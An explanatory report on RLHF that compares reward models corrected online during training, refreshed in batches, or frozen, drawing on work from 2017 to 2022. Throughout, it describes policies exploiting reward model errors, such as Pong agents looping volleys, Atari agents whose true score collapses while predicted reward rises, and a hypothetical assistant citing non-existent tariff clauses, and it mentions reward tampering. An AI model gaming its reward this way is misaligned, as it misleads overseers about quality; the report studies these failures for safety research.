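# Online reward model correction versus frozen reward models in RLHF

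## How reward models are trained and when they are updated

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system toward goals that people can recognize in an example but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three linked processes. People, here called labelers, judge samples of the system's behavior. A second model, the reward model, learns to imitate their judgments. Reinforcement learning adjusts the system being trained, called the policy, to produce behavior that the reward model scores highly.

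In proposals from 2017 and 2018, labelers kept judging the policy's newest behavior, and the reward model changed during training. Developers of language-model assistants mostly held the reward model fixed during policy training and updated it between training runs. The choice affects safety because a reward model imitates human judgment imperfectly, and reinforcement learning reinforces any behavior that scores well, including behavior that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

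RLHF uses a reward model because having people score every output during training would be too expensive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on video games and simulated robots, and judged direct human scoring prohibitively expensive for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their method needed labels on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. The proportions are similar for text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) generated 2 million samples from the policy in a standard run and collected between 5,000 and 60,000 human comparisons for their main experiments. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds to compare two very short video clips. At five seconds each, 2 million judgments would take one person nearly 2,800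 hours, and reading two summaries of an article takes longer than watching two clips.

### From one comparison to a score

Suppose a language model writes two summaries of the same article and a labeler picks the better one. Researchers usually ask for a choice instead of a score because people are bad at scoring. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that labelers struggled to make consistent fine distinctions on a numerical scale.

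The reward model is typically a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number. Say it currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the two scores into a predicted probability that the labeler prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. In the example, the gap between the scores is 1.0, so the predicted probability is 0.73.

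Training then compares the prediction with the labeler's actual choice. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that choice:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the labeler picked A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeler picked B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. The loss pushes the two scores with a force equal to one minus the probability the model assigned to the actual choice, so the surprising label B produces a stronger correction (0.73) than the expected label A (0.27). If a single step moved the scores themselves by that amount, a label for B would lower A from 1.2 to 0.47 and raise B from 0.2 to 0.93, and the reward model would then assign B a 61% chance of winning. Real training takes much smaller steps and changes the network's weights, which all scores share, so a label on this pair also shifts the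 scores of other summaries that resemble A or B. This lets a reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons score any text, but it can also make the model generalize wrongly.

Christiano and colleagues split a tie evenly between the two options, discarded pairs that the labeler could not compare, and assumed a 10% chance that an answer was random. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four options at once, so the denominator of the formula had four terms.

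Lambert (2026) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss, because the loss depends only on the difference between two scores. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. The loss also doesn't cover behavior that no labeler has compared with anything. The score for such behavior is an extrapolation, but it can't be told apart from other scores just by looking at it.

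### What the policy maximizes

Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy on the reward model's score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

In this formula, x is the prompt, y is the response and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for it. The term π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the response, and ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it. The logarithm of their ratio is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the policy makes the response more likely than it was under the starting model. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. If a response scores 2.0, the policy has made it 20 times more likely, and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, which leaves a reward of 1.7. The average log ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of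 how far one probability distribution differs from another, so the penalty is called the KL penalty. Lambert describes it as the most popular restraint of its kind in 2026.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a few responses and to keep it from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. In their experiments on writing style, they asked labelers only about style and also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

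How much protection this gives against a wrong score follows from the mathematics. The policy that maximizes the objective exactly is

π*(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The optimal policy reweights each of the starting model's responses by the exponential of its score divided by β, so any error in the score is also divided by β and exponentiated. With β at 0.1, half a point of undeserved reward multiplies the odds of a response by e^5, about 148, relative to a correctly scored alternative. In practice, policies don't reach this optimum (Ziegler and colleagues measured a significant gap after 2 million samples), but training pushes them toward it. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model but provides no information about which high scores are mistaken.

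### When the reward model changes

New human labels do contain such information, and the three regimes below differ in when those labels arrive.

| | Online reward model training | Batch refresh | Frozen reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose behavior labelers judge | The current policy's | The starting model's at first, then the latest policy's after each run | The starting model's, or that of other earlier models |
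| When labels arrive | Throughout the run | Between runs | Before the run |
| When the reward model changes | Repeatedly during the run | Between runs | Never |
| What the policy can do in between | Move toward an error in the scores until labels on the new behavior reach the next refit | Move toward an error until the run ends | Move toward an error for as long as optimization lasts |

The last two columns overlap because, under batch refresh, the reward model is frozen within each run but changes between runs. Ziegler and colleagues proposed this arrangement for their own future work. They would label a batch of the starting model's outputs, fit the reward model, train the policy with the reward model frozen, then collect a new batch from the trained policy and repeat. So if a developer reports using a frozen reward model, we know only that it was frozen within one run. We don't know whether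 anyone ever corrected it on the resulting policy's behavior, or what happened to the policy in the meantime.

Online training, for its part, is less continuous than the name suggests. Ziegler and colleagues fitted the reward model once before reinforcement learning began and 19 more times during the run, each time from a fresh final layer and on all the labels gathered so far. They set the number of labels required before the nth training sample by the schedule

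l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/T)²)

where N₀ is the number of labels at the start, N the total number of labels and T the total number of training samples. Halfway through the run, three quarters of the labels beyond the initial set had to be in. Because the refits came at equal steps in the label count, they were frequent early on and grew further apart later. How well such a scheme corrects errors depends on the length of these gaps measured against the speed at which the policy is changing, and an online scheme with very few refits comes close to batch refresh.

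### Two meanings of "online"

Work on RLHF also uses "online" to describe how preference data is collected, which is separate from correcting the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues called data collection online when labelers kept judging the current policy's outputs, and offline when the reward model learned only from the starting model's outputs. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Its online procedure draws responses from the current policy in each round, obtains a preference and refits the reward, whereas its offline procedure uses a fixed log. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) likewise limits its focus to reward models that learn interactively and online.

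Much of the later work on language models uses "online" to describe the policy's samples instead. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of training that differed only in whether the responses came from a fixed dataset (offline) or from the current policy (online). The model that ranked the online responses was trained on the same fixed set of comparisons that the offline method used and was never updated, so both kinds would be offline in Ziegler and colleagues' sense.

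Tang and colleagues found that online algorithms generally reached higher quality than offline ones at the same distance from the starting model. This is good evidence for training on fresh samples, but not evidence for or against collecting fresh human labels. Quality also rose and then fell under both online and offline training, so fresh samples did not remove the problem of a fixed proxy.

Other works show how far the meaning of "online" has drifted. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) applies its method to "online RLHF using a pre-trained reward model". *SAIL* (2024) defines online RLHF by its use of samples from the current policy, yet lists among the first examples the 2017 algorithm of Christiano and colleagues, which also kept updating the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) describes RLHF as online in nature but offline in practice, because asking people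 about every response usually costs too much. Online AI Feedback is a mixed case because its labels are current but come from a language model, which picks the better of two fresh responses at every iteration. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, attributes this substitution to the prohibitive cost of human feedback.

*On-policy data* are samples from the current policy, regardless of who or what scores them. *Online reward model training* means continuing to collect labels on such samples during the run and refitting the reward model on them.

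### Distribution shift and exploitation

A hypothetical example shows what can go wrong between refits. A phone company trains an assistant to answer questions about bills. The starting model cites a clause of the company's tariff in about one reply out of ten, nearly always correctly, so labelers tend to prefer replies with citations. The reward model learns to add half a point for any clause number. Hardly any of the labeled replies contain a false citation, so the loss rarely penalizes this shortcut. Reinforcement learning then makes citations more common, and the score keeps rising even when every reply has a citation and many of the cited clauses do not exist.

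Distribution shift is the difference between the replies that the labelers compared, which had few citations, most of them correct, and the replies that the reward model now scores. Citing false clause numbers is reward model exploitation, which is behavior that raises the score without being what the labelers wanted. Distribution shift alone is harmless. An assistant that got better at finding the right clause would also write replies unlike the old ones, and its higher scores would be justified.

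More labels on the starting model's replies would help little in this case, since that model rarely wrote replies that expose the error. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a more general analysis in which standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data. With online reward model training, labelers would soon compare replies containing false citations, and if they looked up the clauses, the next refit could remove the bonus. With batch refresh, the bonus could be removed only after the run, when the assistant had already learned to make false citations. If the reward model stayed frozen permanently, nothing in training would contradict its score.

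If the assistant exploits the reward model in enough of its responses, it becomes worse overall. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but poorly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy earns higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but those higher scores no longer reflect better quality. Exploitation can begin earlier, while average quality is still rising because improvements outweigh it.

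Detecting overoptimization requires a measure of true quality, and human judgments are too expensive to collect at every point of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human labelers and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on response pairs labeled by the large model, then tracked both scores while optimizing against a proxy. This method measures how far a learned score departs from the process that produced its labels, but it cannot detect errors in the labels themselves, such as those made when a tired labeler fails to look up a clause.

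Developers who correct the reward model during training can trust a high score late in the run partly because people have recently judged similar behavior. If they stop correcting it, they must rely on older judgments, on the reward model's ability to generalize from them, and on the KL penalty to keep the policy within the range where both still apply.

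## The case for correcting the reward model during training

DeepMind and OpenAI jointly developed the 2017 version of RLHF, and both described continued labeling as part of what made it safe. In DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that a human can "spot and correct any undesired behaviours" and called this a crucial part of any safety system. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an algorithm that keeps collecting human feedback and refining its estimate of the goal as its behavior improves.

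Labeling on this scale was also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 of computing for an Atari run.

### How the 2017 algorithm kept its reward model current

Labeling, fitting the reward model and training the policy ran as three separate processes, none of which waited for the others. The policy played an Atari video game or moved a robot in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and it kept training while the labeler compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behavior.

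The labeler could watch only a tiny part of the behavior, so the algorithm had to choose which clips to show. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the labels, and used their average score as the reward. To choose questions, the algorithm drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict the labeler's choice, and kept the pairs on which the predictions differed most. A label is more informative when the models give the left clip a 90%, a 60% and a 20% chance of winning than when all three give it about 70%, because in the first case either choice contradicts at least one model's prediction.

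This selection method has a weakness that matters for safety. All three models are trained on labels from the same pool, so if a false shortcut fits those labels, all three may learn it. Their predictions would then agree, and the algorithm would have no reason to request labels for the pairs the shortcut gets wrong. Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

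Labels arrived quickly at first and then more and more slowly. On the robot tasks, a quarter of them covered the random movements of an untrained policy. After that the labeling rate fell in proportion to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

where T is the number of frames so far, so the rate had halved after 2 million frames. On Atari the first 500 comparisons came from an untrained policy and the constant was 5 million, which means that after 50 million frames labels were arriving at about one eleventh of the initial rate. The schedule was a compromise between having a usable reward model from the start and being able to adapt it when the policy reached new situations. To give new labels enough weight, the Atari reward model trained only on the latest 3,000. In a run with 5,500 labels, the oldest 2,500 had therefore dropped out by the end, along with any corrections they contained.

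Christiano and colleagues took precautions in case later labels could not correct early mistakes. Before reinforcement learning began on Atari, they trained the reward model for 200 passes over the initial labels, to lower the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy" from an untrained reward model. They also preferred policy gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that had already worked well with changing rewards. On the robot tasks, they added a bonus for varied behavior, because a policy that keeps repeating the same behavior may explore too little to adapt when the reward changes.

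The algorithm worked well for its time. In the robot tasks, it nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward using 700 human labels. It also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 labels.

### Labels only at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested what online labeling contributed by including a condition called "no online queries", in which the reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the beginning of training. A simulated labeler with access to the task's true reward answered every query by choosing the clip that had earned more. The researchers ran each condition five times with 700 labels on the robot tasks. On Atari, they ran each three times with 5,500 labels, or 5,000 when all the labels came early, so a shortage of labels explains little of the difference in results.

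Policies trained on the early labels did poorly, and some behaved strangely. In Pong, a table-tennis game in which each player tries to get the ball past the other's paddle, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to distribution shift, which left the reward model capturing only part of the true reward. Beginners at Pong constantly lose points and rarely score, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few scored ones. Leike and colleagues added that the reward model can overestimate the reward in situations that nobody has judged.

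Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". Their experiment compared labels on a beginner's behavior with labels spread over the whole run. This is good evidence for the narrower claim that a reward model needs labels on the kind of behavior the policy will later produce, but the experiment did not test whether those labels have to arrive during the run. Batch refresh would also have supplied labels on endless volleys, although only after a policy had learned to play them.

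Testing a reward model on comparisons it has not seen may not reveal its faults before a policy is trained on it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), reward models predicted held-out preferences about as accurately as the preferences they had trained on, yet policies trained on these models earned very little of the true reward. The reward models also scored these policies above policies trained on the true reward, which indicates that the fault lay in the learned rewards and not in the reinforcement learning. The errors became visible only when a policy optimized those rewards.

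### Freezing a reward model that had worked

The reward model in the failed Pong runs had hardly seen competent play. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested a reward model trained on clips that included competent play. They trained policies on nine Atari games. Each policy first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained for 50 million steps, divided into 500 iterations of 100,000 steps. The reward model stayed fixed during each iteration. After each iteration, the labeler compared randomly chosen clips of the policy's latest play, and the reward model trained further on all the labels so far. The fullest schedule had 6,800 labels, 500 from before the first iteration and 6,300 from the rest of training. Ibarz and colleagues chose clips at random because the 2017 method of choosing them by disagreement had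 brought no improvement and slowed the updates.

Strictly speaking, this scheme contains 500 short frozen periods. Ziegler and colleagues, by comparison, fitted their reward model 20 times in a run.

Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best of their full-schedule runs on each game, froze it and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though it had a fully trained reward model from its first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse because it found loopholes in the reward model. Plots of individual runs on these games show the true score collapsing while the predicted score keeps rising.

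The reward models for these games were not obviously bad. With the full schedule and some extra labels generated from the expert's recordings, policies trained online averaged 52,000 points in Private Eye, while the same learning algorithm averaged 42,500 when trained on the game's own score. Ibarz and colleagues blamed the loopholes partly on timing. The learned reward generally tracked the game score well over 1,000 steps but more coarsely over 25, and in some games a policy can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment. Comparisons also don't record how much better one clip is than another. The labeler gives the same answer whether a clip worth 10 points is compared with one worth 11 or one worth 100.

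Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback. They wrote that when feedback continued, the labeler could mark exploitative behavior down as soon as it made up a significant part of what the policy did. Some of their online runs still showed temporary exploitation, with the true score falling as the predicted score rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. These temporary drops support the safety argument, because the exploitation receded while labels kept coming. They also show that the policy behaved badly in the meantime, which is harmless in an Atari game.

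### What the frozen test leaves open

Correcting the reward model was easier with the simulated labeler than it would be with a person. The simulated labeler had access to the game score, so no exploit could make its labels wrong, and its labels were available as soon as an iteration ended. Ibarz and colleagues also trained policies with labels from human contractors. The results were usually similar, but the policies did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors mislabeled between 5% and 10% of comparisons, which seriously hurt performance only in Montezuma's Revenge.

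In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The resulting reward model sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. Collecting new labels throughout these runs did not fix the problem, because the labels were causing it. Ibarz and colleagues treated this as a misalignment between the contractors' goals and the game's score, separate from exploitation. Their claim that exploitation persisted only under frozen feedback is therefore weak evidence about cases in which the labels themselves favor the wrong behavior.

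The frozen test also combined two changes, stopping the labeling and replacing the policy that had trained alongside the reward model with a new one. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of the second change in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained reward models online with a simulated labeler, froze them, and trained new policies on them from a random start. One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labeling but kept the number of labels the same. For each setting, they produced ten reward models and trained five new policies on each.

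Longer training between rounds gave better original policies and worse new ones. McKinney and colleagues think the labels caused this. When the original policy improved a lot between rounds, most of the clips showed good running and few showed the steps from bad running to good. The reward model then worked well for a policy that already ran well, but gave poor guidance to one that still ran badly. They found a related failure in a small two-room environment, where the original policies rarely visited one of the rooms and the reward model wrongly gave it high scores. Averaging five reward models, where Ibarz and colleagues had used one, removed that failure without new labels.

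Part of the collapse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye may have come from training an inexperienced policy with a reward model that had learned mostly from an experienced policy's behavior. McKinney and colleagues said it was unclear whether the failures in more complex tasks had the same cause. A cleaner test would continue training the same policy from a late point in a successful run, updating the reward model with new labels in one arm and freezing it in the other.

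The size of the effect also varies by task. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) includes the same kind of test on two simulated walking robots. On one, new policies trained with the frozen reward model usually did slightly worse than the original policies. On the other, the outcome depended on the method and the number of labels, and some new policies did better than the originals. Freezing a reward model evidently doesn't always cause severe failure, but Ibarz and colleagues showed that it can, even when the reward model has just supported a successful run, and that the predicted score doesn't reveal the failure.

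### Online feedback in the 2018 research agenda

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) built a general research program on this method. They wanted to train agents on tasks well beyond games, with the user giving feedback during training. They based their case for online feedback on the 2017 and 2018 experiments, in which policies had learned to exploit frozen reward models. Without further feedback, they wrote, "loopholes in the reward model that the agent discovers cannot be corrected".

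"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) argues that online feedback would help in two ways. It would adapt the reward model to the situations the policy currently visits, which would ease some distribution shift problems, and it would let the user notice and correct attempts to exploit the reward model. The paper suggests that the agent would ideally help decide when it needs feedback, for instance by using estimates of the reward model's uncertainty, because timely feedback could otherwise become prohibitively expensive.

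Leike and colleagues did not claim that online feedback would be enough. They called exploitation possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling, and said that whether it could be overcome in practice was one of the biggest open questions. Online feedback was one of ten approaches they discussed, and they pointed out that feedback on the policy's own behavior is only reactive. They treated reward tampering as a separate problem, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward, for example by changing the reward model's code or the stored reward value. More accurate scores do not prevent tampering, and Leike and colleagues suggested that it might require more secure software and hardware instead.

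### Five conditions for correction to work

The argument for online correction depends on a sequence of events, which these works describe in pieces. New labels stop an exploit if all of the following hold:

1. The exploit appears in behavior that the algorithm samples for labeling.
2. The labeler judges it soon enough.
3. The labeler recognizes that it is bad.
4. The reward model generalizes correctly from those judgments.
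5. The policy unlearns the exploit after its score has fallen.

Random sampling is likely to find an exploit only if the exploit is fairly common. On the full schedule of Ibarz and colleagues, the labeling rate works out to roughly 50 comparisons after the first iteration and 5 after the last. Five comparisons contain ten clips, so if one clip in a hundred shows the exploit, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the ten will show it. If one clip in five shows it, the chance is about 90%.

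Correcting an exploit also depends on what the labeler can compare it with. Suppose a Pong policy never scores and every clip shows a volley. The labeler can call each pair a tie, but ties only train the reward model to rate the volleys equally, not to rate winning the point higher. In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues got around this by pairing clips from the policy's first attempts with clips from the expert's recordings and automatically labeling the expert's clip as better.

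In these experiments, the simulated labeler gave feedback after every iteration, or a little under two hours of game time. Human labels arrived about every six hours of real time, during which the policy completed about 12 iterations, or some 22 hours of game time. Human corrections therefore reached a policy that had trained on an exploit for much longer. How quickly corrections need to arrive depends on how fast the policy changes and on what the exploit does while it lasts.

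OpenAI acknowledged in 2017 that the algorithm could perform only as well as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. Leike and colleagues assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Using the simulated labeler did not test this assumption, because its answers came from the game score.

A label shows which of two clips is better but not why, so the reward model can generalize from it in different ways. Suppose the reward model scores a clip of an exploit at 5 and clips of two honest ways of playing at 3 each, and a labeler prefers one of the honest clips to the exploit. The reward model can fit this label by raising that honest clip to 6, which leaves the exploit above the other honest clip, or by lowering the exploit to 2, which puts it below both.

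The ordinary loss accepts either solution. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, changed the loss to favor the second. They begin with a reward function that a person has written by hand, train a policy on it, and have a labeler compare the policy's behavior with that of a separate reference policy, so that the exploit always has something to lose to. From the answers they learn a correction g:

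r_new(s, a, s′) = r_hand(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

Here s is the current situation, a is the action taken, and s′ is the next situation. One added term in the loss keeps the correction g near zero for both members of a pair that the handwritten reward already ranks correctly. Another keeps g near zero for the preferred member of a pair that the handwritten reward ranks wrongly, so that g mostly changes the reward for the rejected behavior. Both terms fade over successive rounds, in case the handwritten reward has other kinds of faults.

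In tests with simulated labels on tasks known for reward exploitation, this method matched or beat the alternatives and needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. These results are good evidence that a few labels can repair a bad reward if they cover the behavior the policy learns from it. They do not show that the repair has to happen during training, because the method optimizes a policy against the current reward before requesting each new batch of labels, which makes it closer to batch refresh.

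**Unlearning.** Correcting the reward model does not change the policy's behavior until the policy trains on the corrected model. Ibarz and colleagues used an algorithm that stores past play and learns from it repeatedly. They recomputed the rewards each time they sampled stored play, so after a correction the policy learned from its old exploits at their new, lower reward. The policy gradient methods of Christiano and colleagues learn from fresh behavior, so the policy has to keep trying alternatives to find something better. The temporary drops in the Atari runs suggest that policies can recover, but Christiano and colleagues trained their reward model in advance because they feared that the policy would never unlearn some of what it learned early.

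Repeating the correction helps with some of these conditions more than with others. If random sampling misses an exploit in one iteration, it may well find the exploit in the next, when the policy is probably using it more often. But a labeler who mistakes the exploit for good behavior will probably do so again, and each new label will then raise the exploit's score when it should lower it.

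## The case for fixed reward models refreshed in batches

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues tried both online and offline labeling on a language model. Labelers preferred the online policy's summaries, but the researchers decided to stop labeling online because of problems with engineering and label quality. Both problems grow when a policy has to answer any request instead of writing one kind of text.

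### Two regimes on one language model

Ziegler and colleagues started with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained it on two style tasks, continuing book excerpts in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive way, and two summarization tasks, one with Reddit posts and one with news articles. For each task, they compared online labeling with offline labeling, which covered only the starting model's outputs. Both methods used 5,000 labels for style and 60,000 for summaries.

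The online labels followed the front-loaded schedule l(n). If 10,000 of 60,000 labels are in place at the start, 47,500 are due by the halfway point. The first tenth of the run requires 9,500 new labels and the last tenth only 500, so few new human judgments arrive when the policy has usually moved furthest from its starting model. Training also paused whenever labels fell behind schedule. To avoid this, Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 requests outstanding with Scale AI, the company that supplied the labelers.

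On the style tasks, online labeling made almost no difference. Evaluators split 50–50 on cheerfulness and preferred the online policy 52% to 48% on descriptiveness. For these tasks, 5,000 labels worked about as well as 20,000. On summaries, evaluators preferred the online policy for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, according to the table of human evaluations. (The introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts, which doesn't match the table.) The offline policy's summaries were also often inaccurate.

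The margin on summaries is uncertain because Ziegler and colleagues could not afford to repeat runs with human labelers, so they had no estimate of how much results vary from run to run. In the same table, a policy trained online with 60,000 labels loses 40% to 60% on Reddit posts to one trained with 30,000. They attributed this to noise, and noise that large could account for most of the online policy's lead. Still, the lead appeared on both kinds of summary, and it fits the earlier results from Atari and simulated robots.

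### Why they stopped labeling online

The online system combined data gathering, reward model training and reinforcement learning in a single distributed program. It was much more complicated to build than three separate programs, and a bug in any part broke the whole run. It was also hard to debug because the researchers could not change one part while holding the others fixed. They often switched to offline training to find and fix a fault, then switched back until the next one appeared.

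Online labeling hurt quality control most. Scale AI checked its freelancers by mixing in questions on which several trusted labelers had already agreed. These questions used the starting model's outputs, so at the beginning of a run labelers couldn't tell them from the real ones. As the policy changed, its outputs stopped resembling the test questions, and a careless labeler could in principle have spotted the tests. Training also moved so quickly that by the time Scale AI identified a poor labeler, some of that person's answers might already have trained the reward model. The researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had ended.

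The labels were poor. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two of the researchers agreed 61% of the time, but a researcher and a hired labeler agreed only 38% of the time. Random choice would give 25% agreement. The researchers also failed to notice during training that labelers were rewarding summaries that copied whole sentences. They concluded that data quality had probably limited their results and that online collection had made the data worse.

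Ziegler and colleagues had expected online labeling to be crucial, so they also required fast answers when collecting labels for their offline experiments. Their 64% therefore compares hurried labels on the policy's own outputs with hurried labels on the starting model's outputs. It doesn't measure how online labeling would compare with the slower, more carefully checked labels they hoped to get by labeling offline.

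An accident in the project is also evidence against relying on continued labeling to keep a run safe. A bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so accurate labels pushed the policy in the wrong direction. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy quickly learned to write nothing else, in fluent prose. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. Labelers who can only compare outputs may notice a problem but be unable to stop it. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving every labeler a way to stop a run, modeled on the cord that Toyota workers can pull to halt the assembly line.

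Ziegler and colleagues chose batch refresh for later work, citing a 2016 dialogue study by Li and colleagues that found online and batched training performed similarly in simulation. With batches, developers can take as long as they need to check the labels. They can also use existing statistical methods to pick the most informative examples in a batch, because the labels are used only to train the reward model.

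### Summaries in large batches

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They describe their method as that of Ziegler et al. (2019) "adapted to the batch setting". They sent large batches of comparisons to labelers, retrained the reward model on all labels collected so far, trained policies against it, and repeated the cycle.

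The researchers also changed how they worked with labelers. They trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest. On comparisons that both groups labeled, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These figures can't be compared directly with the 2019 figures because they come from choices between two summaries, where guessing gives 50%. The closer supervision may also explain more of the improvement than the batches do, though working in batches left time for that supervision. Most batches included the same kind of comparison, between summaries by the supervised model and summaries by people, so that the researchers could check whether the labelers' standards were drifting. They found little change.

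Stiennon and colleagues trained four generations of reward models, and the counts in their appendix show that a growing share of the comparisons included summaries from policies trained by reinforcement learning. The first generation learned from about 10,800 comparisons, none of which included such a summary. In the third generation's data, about 6% did. For the fourth and last generation, the researchers added about 17,600 comparisons, 69% of which included one, raising the share in the whole dataset to 23%.

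The last batch included summaries from three smaller policies trained against the third reward model, at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 from the supervised model. The final policy of the same size, trained against the fourth reward model, ended at 18, so labelers had already judged summaries from a policy about as far from the supervised model. Two policies can move equally far in different directions, so the batch may not have represented the final policy's summaries well, but the fourth reward model extrapolated less than one trained only on the supervised model's summaries would have.

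Stiennon and colleagues chose which policies to sample as they went along, and thought a simpler, more systematic procedure could probably reproduce their results.

### From one task to any request

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They said that labeling and policy training could alternate indefinitely, with new comparisons drawn from the best current policy. But most of their comparisons came from supervised policies, which had learned by imitating answers written by people, and only some from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Of the batched pipelines described here, InstructGPT's relied least on labeled outputs from the policies being corrected.

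The case for live labeling is weaker for an assistant than for an Atari game, partly because an assistant's labels have to cover many kinds of request, while every label in Pong concerns the same game. Of the customer requests in the InstructGPT reward data, 45.6% were for open-ended writing, 11.2% for brainstorming, 4.2% for summarization (the only task in the previous project), and 1.9% for extracting information from a text. If 1,000 fresh labels arrived before a refit and followed these proportions, only about 19 would concern extraction, and they could easily miss an exploit confined to such requests.

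Each judgment also takes longer. Christiano's contractors needed three to five seconds to compare two clips. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of labeler hours on about 65,000 comparisons, or about two minutes each even if "thousands" means only two thousand. Conversations with an assistant can take even longer to judge. In the last batch of labels for *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's family of language models, a conversation with one of its two candidate answers averaged 1,008 tokens, or roughly 750 words, nearly double the average in the first batch. Someone who hadn't seen the conversation before would need three minutes to read that much at 250 words a minute, and would then have to read the other answer.

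The judgments also require more knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, whom they asked to work out what each customer had wanted, consider whether answers were true or harmful, and skip requests that were too unclear. For safety testing, Meta brought in more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. They worked in rounds over several months, in subteams that each focused on one kind of risk or one method of attack, and their findings went into later training. Over several rounds, the number of prompts per person per hour that drew a violating answer from the smallest model fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Many things changed between rounds, so the drop can't all be credited to refreshed reward models, but it does show that expert scrutiny can improve a model even when the findings aren't added during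 a training run.

### Weekly refreshes

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a shorter cycle, which Anthropic researchers repeated roughly once a week for about five weeks. In each round, they had labelers compare responses from their latest policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models, and then trained new policies. They called the procedure "iterated online RLHF", which is batch refresh in this report's terms, and noted that their use of "online" was unusual because they trained a new model in each iteration.

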